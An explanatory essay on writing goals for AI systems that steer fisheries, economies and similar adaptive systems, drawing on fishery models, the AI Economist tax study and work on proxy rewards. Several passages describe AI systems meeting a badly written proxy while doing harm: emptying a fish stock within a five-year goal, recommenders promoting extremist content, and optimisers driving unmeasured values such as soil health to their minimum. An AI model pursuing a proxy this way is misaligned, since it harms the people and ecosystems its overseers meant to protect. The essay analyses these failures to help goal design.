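# Goal specification for AI systems that manage complex adaptive systems

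## What complex adaptive systems are and how an AI system steers one

Goal specification means writing down what an AI system should achieve: what it should measure, how much each measure counts, which limits it must keep to and how far ahead it should look. This is fairly easy for software that sorts photographs but much harder for software that steers an economy, a fishery or a power grid, because the people and organisms inside react to the steering, and some of their reactions are not in any model.

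Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, defined complex adaptive systems as systems of many components, or agents, that interact and adapt or learn. His examples include markets, ecosystems, the immune system and the internet. The agents all act at once. Each follows conditional rules (if this signal arrives, take that action), recombines old rules to cope with new situations, and over time replaces rules that work badly. These replacements cause most of the difficulty in writing a goal for the system, because a goal that suited the agents' behaviour last year may not suit their behaviour this year.

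### A jet engine and a fishery

A jet engine is complicated rather than complex. It has thousands of parts, and few people could explain all of them, but the parts do not adapt when an engineer changes the fuel setting. An engineer who can describe each part accurately can therefore probably predict how the whole engine will behave. Simon Fraser University's *Simple Distinctions* uses this predictability to separate complicated systems from complex ones. Krakauer (2019), in *Emergent Engineering*, lists the working assumptions behind such machines. Engineers use principles that hold for the parts alone and together, make the parts as free of faults as they can, keep the machine in a range where effects stay proportional to causes, and suppress any tendency of the parts to adapt.

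In a fishery, fish breed, compete and eat one another. Skippers move to other grounds or buy different gear when a rule changes, and managers then change the rule again. In *Governing fisheries as complex adaptive systems*, Mahon, McConney and Roy (2008) wrote that conventional management treats fisheries as predictable and controllable when they are neither. They concluded that management should put much of its effort into helping the fishery organise itself, learn and adapt.

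Specialists disagree about how much of the difficulty of managing a fishery comes from missing knowledge. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) attributes much of it to scientific uncertainty about the ocean, which the strategic behaviour of the people involved then magnifies. In *A Basis for Understanding Fishery Management Complexities*, Dudley (2003) argues that many troubled fisheries are well studied and that missing data is not the main problem. He blames the interactions among fish, fishers, agencies and politicians, and complains that models often describe the fish in great detail and the people hardly at all. On both accounts, people's behaviour adds to the difficulty, so better surveys alone would not make a fishery as predictable as a machine.

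### Feedback, delay, threshold and adaptation

A feedback effect is a consequence of an action that changes the conditions for later actions. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the original change. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the cycle repeats until the loudspeaker squeals. Balancing feedback counteracts the original change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Most real systems contain many loops of both kinds, and *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a paper on simulation in animal nutrition, attributes their behaviour to shifts in which loop dominates. For example, a small fish population with plenty of food grows because more adults produce more young. As the population gets larger, food runs short and the balancing loop becomes dominant.

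Delay is the time between an action and its effect. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly, the systems analyst Donella Meadows describes the shower in an old London hotel, where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. A bather who keeps turning the tap until the water feels right will turn it much too far. The bather's adjustments form a sound balancing loop, but the delay makes the water swing between too hot and too cold.

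A threshold is a point past which a system moves to a different state and does not easily return. Someone leaning out of a canoe can lean a little further each time and still recover by sitting up, but once the canoe rolls over, sitting up no longer helps.

Adaptation means the parts change their behaviour in response to each other or to attempts to steer them. For example, drivers who learn where a speed camera is brake just before it and speed up after it. The camera records lawful speeds, but traffic on the road as a whole may be hardly slower than before.

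### Why direct control tends to misfire

These properties suggest that straightforward attempts to control a complex adaptive system tend to have unintended consequences. For example, a city widens its highways to reduce congestion, but the new space attracts more drivers and the congestion returns. A park introduces a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator also eats native ones. A central bank cuts interest rates to help growth, investors take bigger risks with cheap money, and the resulting bubble bursts. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less careful when case numbers fell and more careful when they rose, so infections stayed near the level where each case produces one more, and many policies achieved surprisingly little.

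Feedback can make a complex adaptive system resist an intervention or respond to it disproportionately. Because the system's behaviour emerges from interactions, nobody can find the cause of a failure by inspecting the parts one at a time. Standard engineering remedies therefore help less than expected. Dividing the system into modules fails when the modules adapt to each other, and spare capacity makes a machine safer but an ecosystem or a market harder to analyse. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) takes a similar view of economies, which may hardly react to an attempt at control or, near a tipping point, may shift abruptly into a new state. Because an economy's members respond to information, a forecast can also cause or prevent the outcome it predicts, and in some cases nobody can tell beforehand which it will do.

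The illustrations are stylised, and a list of failures doesn't show how often failures occur. Some cases are documented, however, and *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* cites two. People in South East Asia dug wells to avoid diarrhoea from dirty surface water, which exposed a huge population to arsenic in the groundwater. British builders made homes more airtight to save energy, which raised exposure to radon, a radioactive gas. Neither harm required the system to adapt, because the arsenic and radon were already there and the planners had left them out of their picture of the problem. Sterman (2006), in *Learning from Evidence in a Complex World*, explains that such errors last because effects arrive late and far from their cause, and because people's mental models lead them to wrong conclusions that seem to confirm themselves.

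Complex adaptive systems can sometimes be steered. Krakauer points to vaccines and auctions, which succeed because they use the system's own adaptive parts. A vaccine supplies very little immunity itself, and the immune system produces the rest. Holland thinks every carefully studied complex adaptive system has lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect. He adds that we have no theory of where to look for them.

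### The steering loop

An AI system that steers a fishery goes round the same loop as a human manager:

1. It measures. A survey estimates how many tonnes of fish are in the water.
2. It compares the measurement with the goal, for instance a healthy stock and a steady income for the fleet.
3. It acts, say by setting next year's catch limit.
4. The system responds. Fish breed or fail to breed, and skippers comply, move elsewhere or cheat.
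5. It measures again, and the new measurement mixes the effects of its own action with those of the weather and of decisions from years ago.

The fifth step is harder than it looks. Dudley's fishery model accounts for the delay before young fish join the adult stock, and a manager who ignores that delay will credit or blame the wrong year's catch limit. Holland calls the general problem credit assignment and compares it to chess, where a player learns at the end that she has won but not which early move made the win possible.

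The state is the condition of the managed system at a given moment. An action is something the AI system can do to it. The policy is the rule by which the AI system chooses an action from what it observes. The reward is a number that measures how well the AI system is doing. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to raise the reward. Other fields have their own words for much the same things. Holland matches the objective function in control theory with profit in economics, fitness in biology and payoff in games.

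The standard notation for the loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of five items, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states | tonnes of fish, number of boats |
| $A$ | the possible actions | catch limits |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | the probability that state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$ | how stock and fleet change in a year |
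| $R(s, a)$ | the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ | value of the year's catch |
| $\gamma$ | a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | how much next year counts against this year |

The policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

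With $\gamma = 0.95$ and one step a year, a tonne of fish landed twenty years from now counts about 36 per cent as much as a tonne landed today. In practice the AI system receives survey data rather than the true state, so its policy chooses actions based on observations. The rest of the scheme stays the same.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. $P$ is also fixed in this notation, so the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each result. This holds well enough for a turbine, but not for skippers who have learned to get round a catch limit, unless the modeller includes their learning in the state. Holland expects optima and steady states in complex adaptive systems to be short-lived at best, because the agents keep changing their rules.

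In late 2026, AI systems do more of this steering in some settings than in others. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI outputs now shape priorities, allocation and timing in public administration, health monitoring, automated driving and supply chains. In automated driving, the software itself acts. In the other areas, an organisation usually applies its own rules and authority to the output before anything happens. The output is then closer to advice, although advice that officials follow routinely is hard to tell from a decision. Shen and colleagues, whose affiliations include a company in this business, concede that nobody has yet verified the power of AI in real systems of such complexity, and some of the evidence they cite for its spread dates from as early as 2014. In tax policy, central banking and fisheries, which they do not list,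 AI systems that choose the policy exist mainly in simulation. Research on power grids also relies heavily on simulation. Holland's caution that exploratory computer models show only what could happen applies to all of this simulation work.

### Known and unknown feedback

The AI system, or the people who train it, must choose a policy using some model of how the fishery behaves. Known feedback is a feedback effect that the model includes, even if the effect's size is uncertain. Unknown feedback is a feedback effect that the model lacks, even if every skipper in the harbour knows about it.

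A toy fishery with invented numbers makes the difference plain. The Schaefer model, the standard textbook formula on which Dudley builds, gives next year's stock $B_{t+1}$ from this year's stock $B_t$ and the catch $C_t$:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + rB_t\left(1 - \frac{B_t}{K}\right) - C_t$$

Here $K$ is the largest stock that the water can support and $r$ is the growth rate of a small stock. If $K$ is 100,000 tonnes, $r$ is 0.4 and the present stock is 50,000 tonnes, the stock grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, its maximum growth, and an annual catch limit of 10,000 tonnes keeps it level indefinitely. The formula already contains one known feedback effect, since fishing changes the stock and the stock changes the growth.

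Now suppose skippers respond to the limit by landing another 2,000 tonnes a year without reporting it. The model has no term for this, and the manager leaves the limit unchanged. The real stock falls by 4 per cent in the first year, which would be hard to tell from survey error. After five years it has fallen by 21 per cent. It runs out in the fourteenth year, with more than half of the loss in the last five years.

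Repeated surveys could catch the decline in time, provided that they were accurate and somebody acted on them. They would not show whether the cause was unrecorded landings, disease or warm water. A modeller who had only guessed that unrecorded landings were between zero and 30 per cent would be much better off, because a cautious manager can lower the catch limit to allow for a known effect of uncertain size. Fitting the model more closely to past data would not solve the problem, because, as Helbing and Balietti note, the usual calibration methods do not identify relevant variables that the modeller has overlooked.

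### A badly written goal and a goal the AI system failed to learn

If the fishery collapses under an AI system's management, the written goal may have been wrong, or the system may have failed to learn how to meet a correct goal. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses three terms that help distinguish these failures. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they put into the system, and it is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. The revealed specification is what the system does once it is running. A badly written goal is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and a failure to learn is a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

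In the fishery, the designers may want a coast where people can still make a living from fish in fifty years, but specify the goal as the value of recorded landings over the next five. An AI system that fishes the stock down to nothing by the end of the fifth year may have met that goal perfectly. Another AI system, whose goal does cover the fifty years, may wreck the stock in the first warm summer because it was trained only on simulated years with cool water, even though its goal was sound.

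The two collapses look alike from the harbour. One way to tell them apart is to score the result by the written goal. If the collapse scores well, the goal is at fault. If it scores badly and a better result was within reach, the fault is in the learning. The two faults need different repairs, because more training helps an AI system that has not learned to pursue a good goal, but makes a system with a bad goal better at pursuing it.

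Goal specification deals with badly written goals, including those that looked reasonable only because the model behind them left out a feedback effect. For example, recorded landings are a tolerable proxy for the real catch until skippers start landing fish without reporting them. Rudner and Toner give an example from social media, where companies trained recommendation systems to keep users engaged and the systems apparently learned that extremist material keeps some users very engaged. They think the most worrying errors for anyone deciding where to use machine learning are slow ones that pass every test and appear only after long use or at large scale. In a fishery, where each feedback cycle takes a year, the fish could be gone before a test had run long enough to expose such an error.

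## What a goal for such a system has to state

A goal for a managed system has to state six things: what to measure, how to combine the measures, whose interests count, where the system's boundary lies, how far ahead to look, and what must never happen. A fishery goal with all six might read: "Raise the value of the catch, and prefer steady catches to erratic ones. Give commercial crews and anglers equal weight. Treat the seals as part of the system. Look ahead indefinitely, with a discount rate of 2 per cent a year. Never let the stock fall below 30,000 tonnes." Most goals omit some of these parts, but the missing parts get a value anyway. A reward formula with no term for anglers gives them a weight of zero, and if nobody discussed the time horizon, the training program uses whatever discount factor a programmer entered.

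Everyone involved can easily assume that somebody else has made these choices. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best policy, while economists put much of their effort into estimating the objectives people already have. Neither task involves deciding what a public system ought to aim at.

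### What to measure

Rewarding the weight of fish caught and rewarding the weight of large fish caught sound like nearly the same goal. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, found that they can lead to very different fishing. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, Canada, where managers cap the catch on about 30 lakes. In the simulation, most years produce an ordinary number of young fish, but about one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times as many. Each run lasted 1,000 simulated years, and the researchers scored the catch in three ways:

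- The yield goal adds up the weight of all fish caught.
- The risk-averse goal raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding up. Two catches of 10 tonnes then score 7.96, while 20 tonnes in one year and nothing in the next score 6.03. The yield goal rates the two histories equal.
- The trophy goal counts only fish older than ten years.

For each goal, they optimised several harvest rules. Some were simple, such as catching the same fraction of the stock every year. Others were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One network received only a survey estimate of the stock's total weight, and another also received the average weight of a fish.

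Under the trophy goal, the network that received the average weight fished in pulses. After a bumper year for young fish, it stopped fishing, waited until those fish were roughly 10 to 15 years old, and fished in a short burst at a rate of about 75 per cent. This earned about 30 per cent more than any other rule. Rules that did not receive the average weight kept fairly steady rates even when the researchers optimised them for trophies, because total weight alone does not distinguish many small fish from a few large ones. Under the risk-averse goal, nearly all the optimised rules settled close to a steady 12 or 13 per cent a year.

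Under the yield goal, optimised rules with very different patterns, from steady fishing to pulses, produced almost the same total yield. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues welcome this, since it suggests that managers can pursue other aims while losing little yield. It is also the most awkward result for anyone writing a goal, because "maximise yield" alone leaves open whether crews work every year or in bursts, and accidents of training may determine which pattern the AI system adopts. The simulation doesn't model crews, so it leaves out effects of a long closure such as skippers selling their boats.

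### How to combine the measures

A government that wants both a productive economy and an equal one needs to specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A social welfare function is a formula that does this by combining many people's wellbeing into one number. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI tax planner on two such functions.

The simulated economy has four or ten workers, who move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins a house and the most skilled can earn up to 30. Each worker learns by reinforcement learning to earn coins without working too hard. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner sees incomes and market prices but not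 skills.

The workers and the planner are hard to train together because each one's learning changes the problem the others face. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually and largely at random. As a result, the workers had learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. Because the model includes the workers' response to taxation, that response is known feedback.

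One goal was equality times productivity:

$$W_1 = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right) \sum_i C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of coins that worker $i$ holds, $N$ is the number of workers, and $G$ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same. The other goal was a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on poorer workers:

$$W_2 = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i}, \qquad u_i = \frac{C_i^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L_i$$

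The weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.23$, each extra coin is worth a little less to a worker than the last. The formula subtracts the labour $L_i$ the worker has put in.

Equality times productivity sounds like an even-handed compromise, but some algebra turns it into a sum over pairs of workers that counts only the poorer member of each pair:

$$W_1 = \frac{2}{N-1} \sum_{i<j} \min(C_i, C_j)$$

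The weight of a worker's coins therefore depends only on the worker's rank, and the richest worker's weight is zero. For four workers with 10, 20, 40 and 80 coins, the two goals give these weights:

| Coins held | Weight of each coin in equality times productivity | Weight of the worker's utility in the inverse-income formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.33 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 13% |
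| 80 | 0 | 7% |

If the richest worker's holding doubled to 160 coins and nobody else's changed, productivity would rise from 150 to 230, equality would fall exactly enough to cancel the gain, and the score would stay at 73.3. The richest worker's output raises the score only when taxes or trade pass some of it to the others. The score also has no term for labour. A tax schedule under which everybody worked twice as hard for a few more coins each would raise the score, but might well reduce utility as the utility formula measures it.

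Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with the Saez tax, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez that computes the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a simple one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the economy with building and trade it did better than the formula:

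| Number of workers | Gain over the Saez tax, equality times productivity | Gain over the Saez tax, inverse-income utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

This is partly because the Saez formula treats workers as independent of one another. In the simulation, when the tax rate on the best builder's income rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, which reduced the gatherers' incomes even though they were far outside that bracket. The AI planner also had to cope with workers who learned to shift income between tax years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. They did this under the planner's taxes but not under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates rise steadily with income.

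With four workers, the two goals produced similar tax schedules. With ten, overall rates were lower under equality times productivity, and rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins followed a different pattern. Whether the Saez tax or the US schedule is better also depends on the formula chosen. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on inverse-income utility, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

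The researchers add that nobody can explain the learned schedules intuitively, which would make it hard for a legislature to check a schedule against the goal behind it. They also say the results are not ready for use in real policy. The workers are few and perfectly self-interested, and the planner's advantage was smaller with ten workers than with four, although two economy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

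### Whose interests count

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. A fishing company's AI system that raises profit by emptying the neighbours' fishing grounds is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

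Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the developer is dismayed to learn this, the system has failed at direct alignment, because its goal was narrower than what he wanted. If he learns of it and carries on, the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but better programming can only be expected to help in the first. In the second, the developer is getting what he asked for, and Korinek and Balwit think such cases need outside pressure from laws, social norms or markets.

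In economics, an externality is an effect on other people who have neither agreed to it nor been compensated for it. Social alignment requires an AI system to give externalities the weight that society would, not to avoid them all. Social welfare functions are the obvious way to set that weight, and Korinek and Balwit describe two common ones. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. If utility is proportional to consumption, this sum reduces to total consumption, regardless of who gets what. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the worst-off person's utility. With two workers, equality times productivity is equivalent to a Rawlsian function, because it equals twice the poorer worker's coins.

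These functions assume society can rank all the options, and often it can't. Suppose a lake could have a steady commercial catch, a trophy fishery or a complete closure. Crews prefer them in that order. Anglers rank the trophy fishery first, then closure, because it lets the fish grow, and the commercial catch last. Conservationists rank closure first, then the commercial catch, and put the trophy fishery last because it removes the oldest fish. If the groups are equal in size, two-thirds of people prefer the commercial catch to the trophy fishery, two-thirds prefer the trophy fishery to closure, and two-thirds prefer closure to the commercial catch. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that every general method of combining individual rankings has some problem of this kind unless one person dictates the result.

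Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. People who can't agree on a complete ranking may still agree on parts of it, for instance that saving lives is good, and an AI system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts those parts. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. This standard is sensible for judging an AI system, but it helps little in setting next year's catch limit, which has to be a specific number even when the crews and the anglers disagree. Somebody will choose that number or the reward formula that produces it.

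Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, distinguish three kinds of power and tie each to a part of the reinforcement learning set-up. Decision-making power belongs to whoever writes the reward function, which can put one group's interests ahead of another's. Agenda-setting power belongs to whoever decides what forms the reward function and the simulated environment may take. World-making power belongs to whoever defines the states and actions, since people may come to accept these definitions as the way things are.

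Chapman and colleagues discuss a proposed AI system for climate policy whose actions are a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and nature protection. Companies with money at stake have an interest in which actions are included. A technology company that supplies the software also helps frame the problem, even if elected officials keep the final decision. Blame also becomes harder to assign. If a fish stock collapses under catch limits set by an AI system, anyone suing for negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the developer can reply that the policy came out of training and nobody could have foreseen it. Chapman and colleagues recommend consulting the affected communities while the problem is still being defined, keeping the code and data open, and settling legal responsibility early.

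Their argument is about what could happen. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning in environmental policy was still mostly a proposal and that people with power decided how to frame environmental problems before it came along. They also document no case of a company designing a reward function to serve its own interests. But the choices they worry about are real. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues chose their three goals themselves and left stakeholder involvement outside the scope of their study. That is reasonable in research, but on a real lake the same choice would settle a dispute between people who fish for food and people who fish for trophies.

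### Where the system's boundary lies

The simplest boundary for a fishery contains only one fish stock. Chapman and colleagues point out that the state could also include the rest of the ecosystem, or the people who depend on it, and that the policy would then change even if the available actions stayed the same. The boundary also includes the actions the AI system can take. A system that can close particular areas in particular seasons will manage the same fish differently from one that can only set an annual quota.

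The model and the goal can cover different parts of the system. Suppose the model includes seals because they eat fish, but the goal gives seals no value. Training could then produce a policy that keeps seal numbers down, since fewer seals mean more fish to catch. Leaving seals out of the model too would remove the incentive to reduce their numbers, but the policy would then not account for their effect on the fish. Widening the model without widening the goal can therefore lead to more damage than keeping both narrow.

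In the AI tax experiment's closed economy, all the revenue goes back to the workers and none of them can move abroad, so a tax that would drive builders out of a real country cannot do so in the simulation. The planner's taxes also depend on conditions inside the economy. In some versions, Zheng and colleagues put impassable water across the map, which left some workers without direct access to wood. The goal was always equality times productivity, but the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins more lightly than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled builders lived on the side with wood, and more heavily when they did not. A goal stated in words, such as "balance equality and productivity", therefore leaves much of the tax schedule undetermined.

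### How far ahead to look

The discount rate is the rate at which later outcomes count for less in the goal. In a fishery, it can determine whether any fish remain. Suppose a stock $x$ grows each year by $F(x) = rx(1 - x/K)$, as in the earlier toy fishery, fish sell at a constant price, and catching them costs nothing. The manager keeps the stock level by catching each year's growth, and is considering whether to reduce it a little further.

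1. One extra tonne caught now earns the price of one tonne.
2. The stock is then a tonne smaller for good, so every later year's growth, and therefore the catch, is smaller by $F'(x) = r(1 - 2x/K)$ tonnes.
3. At a discount rate $d$, losing $F'(x)$ tonnes every year for ever is equivalent to losing $F'(x)/d$ tonnes today.
4. The extra tonne is worth catching as long as that loss is less than one tonne, which means as long as $F'(x) < d$.

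The manager should stop where the two are equal. Solving $r(1 - 2x/K) = d$ gives the best long-run stock:

$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right)$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $K = 1$:

| Discount rate $d$ | Best stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.124 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 0 |

Fishing the stock down from 0.5 to 0.4 yields a one-time extra catch of 0.1 but reduces the catch by 0.005 every year afterwards. Without discounting, the losses overtake the gain after twenty years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, all future losses together are worth only 0.05 today, less than the 0.1 gained, so fishing down is the better choice. Fish left in the water are in effect money in an account, with their growth as the interest. Once the discount rate $d$ reaches $r$, no stock, however small, grows fast enough to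 be worth keeping. For a slow-growing species with $r = 0.05$, a discount rate of 5 per cent is enough to make zero the best stock.

The result goes back to the mathematician Colin Clark. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that an influential 1962 study concluded that a private owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. Clark disputed this in 1971, and in two 1973 articles he showed that under special circumstances a rational owner could deliberately drive the stock to the brink of extinction. Clark and Munro set out the general rule in 1975, and Clark's book *Mathematical Bioeconomics* followed in 1976.

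The extreme case, in which extinction is optimal, depends heavily on the assumption that fishing costs nothing. Usually fish become harder to find as they become scarcer, so a larger stock makes fishing cheaper and is worth more to the owner. Hatcher shows in *Renewable resource exploitation* that this effect can push the best stock above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. Species that gather in dense schools get less protection from this effect, because boats can find them even when few are left. Munro and Sumaila also cite a stricter condition from Clark, under which extinction is optimal if the last fish is still profitable to catch and the discount rate is more than twice the growth rate.

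Other economists narrowed the result further. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when benefits are not proportional to the catch, a high interest rate makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that a related extinction result depends on special assumptions about how fishing works. A 2007 paper in *Science* claimed that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the stock that gives the largest catch, even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues objected, and Munro and Sumaila still called the debate vigorous in 2015. Extinction as the best policy is therefore a special case, but the more general finding that a higher discount rate favours a smaller stock is much better supported.

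In reinforcement learning, the discount rate is implicit in the factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. With one step a year, $d = 1/\gamma - 1$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.95 means a discount rate of about 5.3 per cent and a best stock of about 0.45 in the table's fishery. The annual rate also depends on the length of the step. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 is about 1 per cent a year if the AI system acts yearly, but nearly 13 per cent if it acts monthly. In the tax experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.998 with 100 steps to a year, so a gain in welfare counted 18 per cent less if it came a year later, and nothing after the tenth year counted. Zheng and colleagues list this number in a table of training settings, next to the learning rates. A programmer might well adjust it there to make training run better, which would also change how much later welfare counts.

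How far ahead to look depends partly on whose interests count, because some of the people affected by a fifty-year plan are not born yet. In *Equilibrium management of fisheries with altruistic overlapping generations*, Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2011) let the present generation discount its own future at one rate and the future of later generations at another. The combined discount rate then changes over time, so a plan that looks best today may not look best later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In their model, the resulting policy did not depend on how much the present generation cared about people not yet born, as long as it cared at all.

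A goal can also protect fish stocks without a lower discount rate. Munro and Sumaila note that people value the existence of a species apart from any catch, and that including this value in the goal can effectively limit fishing even when fishing costs don't depend on the stock. If the public cares about having fish as well as eating them, a goal that counts only the catch leaves out something they value, which should be added directly rather than compensated for by lowering the discount rate.

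### What must never happen

If a goal gives the fish stock a weight, a high enough price for fish will always outweigh it, whereas a limit on the stock applies at any price. In the worked example, a rule that the stock must never fall below 0.3 changes nothing at a discount rate of 10 per cent, because the best stock is already 0.4. At 25 and 50 per cent, the rule keeps the stock at 0.3 instead of 0.25 and zero respectively.

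A limit does this only if the optimiser can't move it. One rule in the walleye study, based on a Canadian government default, stops all fishing when the stock falls below a set point. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also tried letting the optimiser set that point. For the yield goal, it kept a closing point but set it lower than the default. For the trophy goal, it set the point to zero, so the rule never closed the fishery but still reduced the fishing rate as the stock shrank.

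The tax planner, by contrast, worked under limits that it could not trade away. All workers faced the same tax schedule, and no rate could exceed 100 per cent. The planner could not impose a special tax on the best builder, even if that would have raised its score, because the researchers had left such taxes out of its possible actions. Rights work in much the same way in Korinek and Balwit's account. They protect a few things on which nearly everyone agrees and leave the remaining choices open. People who would argue for years about how much weight to give crews and anglers may agree fairly quickly that the lake should not end up empty.

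Limits on outcomes are harder to keep than limits on actions. Software can rule out a tax rate of 120 per cent, but it can't guarantee the size of a fish stock, which depends on the weather, and managers know that size only from surveys. The walleye simulation assumes a typical survey error of 10 per cent, which can make a stock of 28,000 tonnes appear to be 30,800. A manager who must never let the stock fall below 30,000 tonnes would then let fishing continue. A limit on the stock therefore has to state how sure the manager must be that the stock is above it, or what margin to leave for error.

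## What happens to things the goal leaves out

A rule that the fish stock must never fall below 30,000 tonnes does not protect seabirds, clean water or the harbour's last boatyard unless somebody adds a rule for each. Nobody can list everything that people value in a fishery, so every written goal leaves something out. The omissions tend to be things that are hard to measure. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that AI systems optimise what designers can measure, and that convenient measures such as clicks and watch time often work against wellbeing, which is hard to measure. In a fishery, the landings can be weighed, but there is no similar way to measure an old skipper's knowledge of the fishing grounds.

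### Competition for shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions are costly. Their model rests on five assumptions:

- People care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A function $U$ gives the true value of each combination.
- The attributes compete. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ rises with every attribute, so more of one thing leaves less room for the others.
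- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy names only some of the attributes and rises with each one it names.
- The AI system changes the world gradually and continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

From these assumptions they prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

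Take a farm that divides a budget of 10 between output $x$ and soil health $y$, with a true value of $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. It starts at (2, 8), and the AI system's proxy rewards output alone:

| Output $x$ | Soil health $y$ | True value | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | −0.02 |
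| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | −0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | −0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −0.84 |

An attribute that the goal leaves out can sometimes fall to its minimum without any loss. If the farm's true value were $x + 0.1y$, the best possible outcome would leave the soil bare, so a proxy that ignored soil would do no harm.

### Why early success misleads

A trial that took the farm from (2, 8) to (5, 5) would be a success by any test, because output and true value both rise. Anyone who compared the two would conclude that output is a good measure of how the farm is doing. The next step lowers the farm's true value by about half a per cent, which would be hard to detect in real data. Nearly two-thirds of the total fall from the peak comes in the last step, when the soil is almost gone.

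The pattern arises because each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before, while each remaining unit of soil is worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is the gain in true value from a little more of the attribute, divided by the resources it uses up:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

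At (2, 8), the sensitivity of output is 0.35 and that of soil is 0.18, so moving resources into output helps. The sensitivities are equal at (5, 5). At (9, 1), they are 0.17 and 0.50, so moving resources into output does harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Optimizing a proxy made of only the first two raised total value at first, but the gain soon levelled off and then turned into a loss. Proxies made of any other pair also led to a loss.

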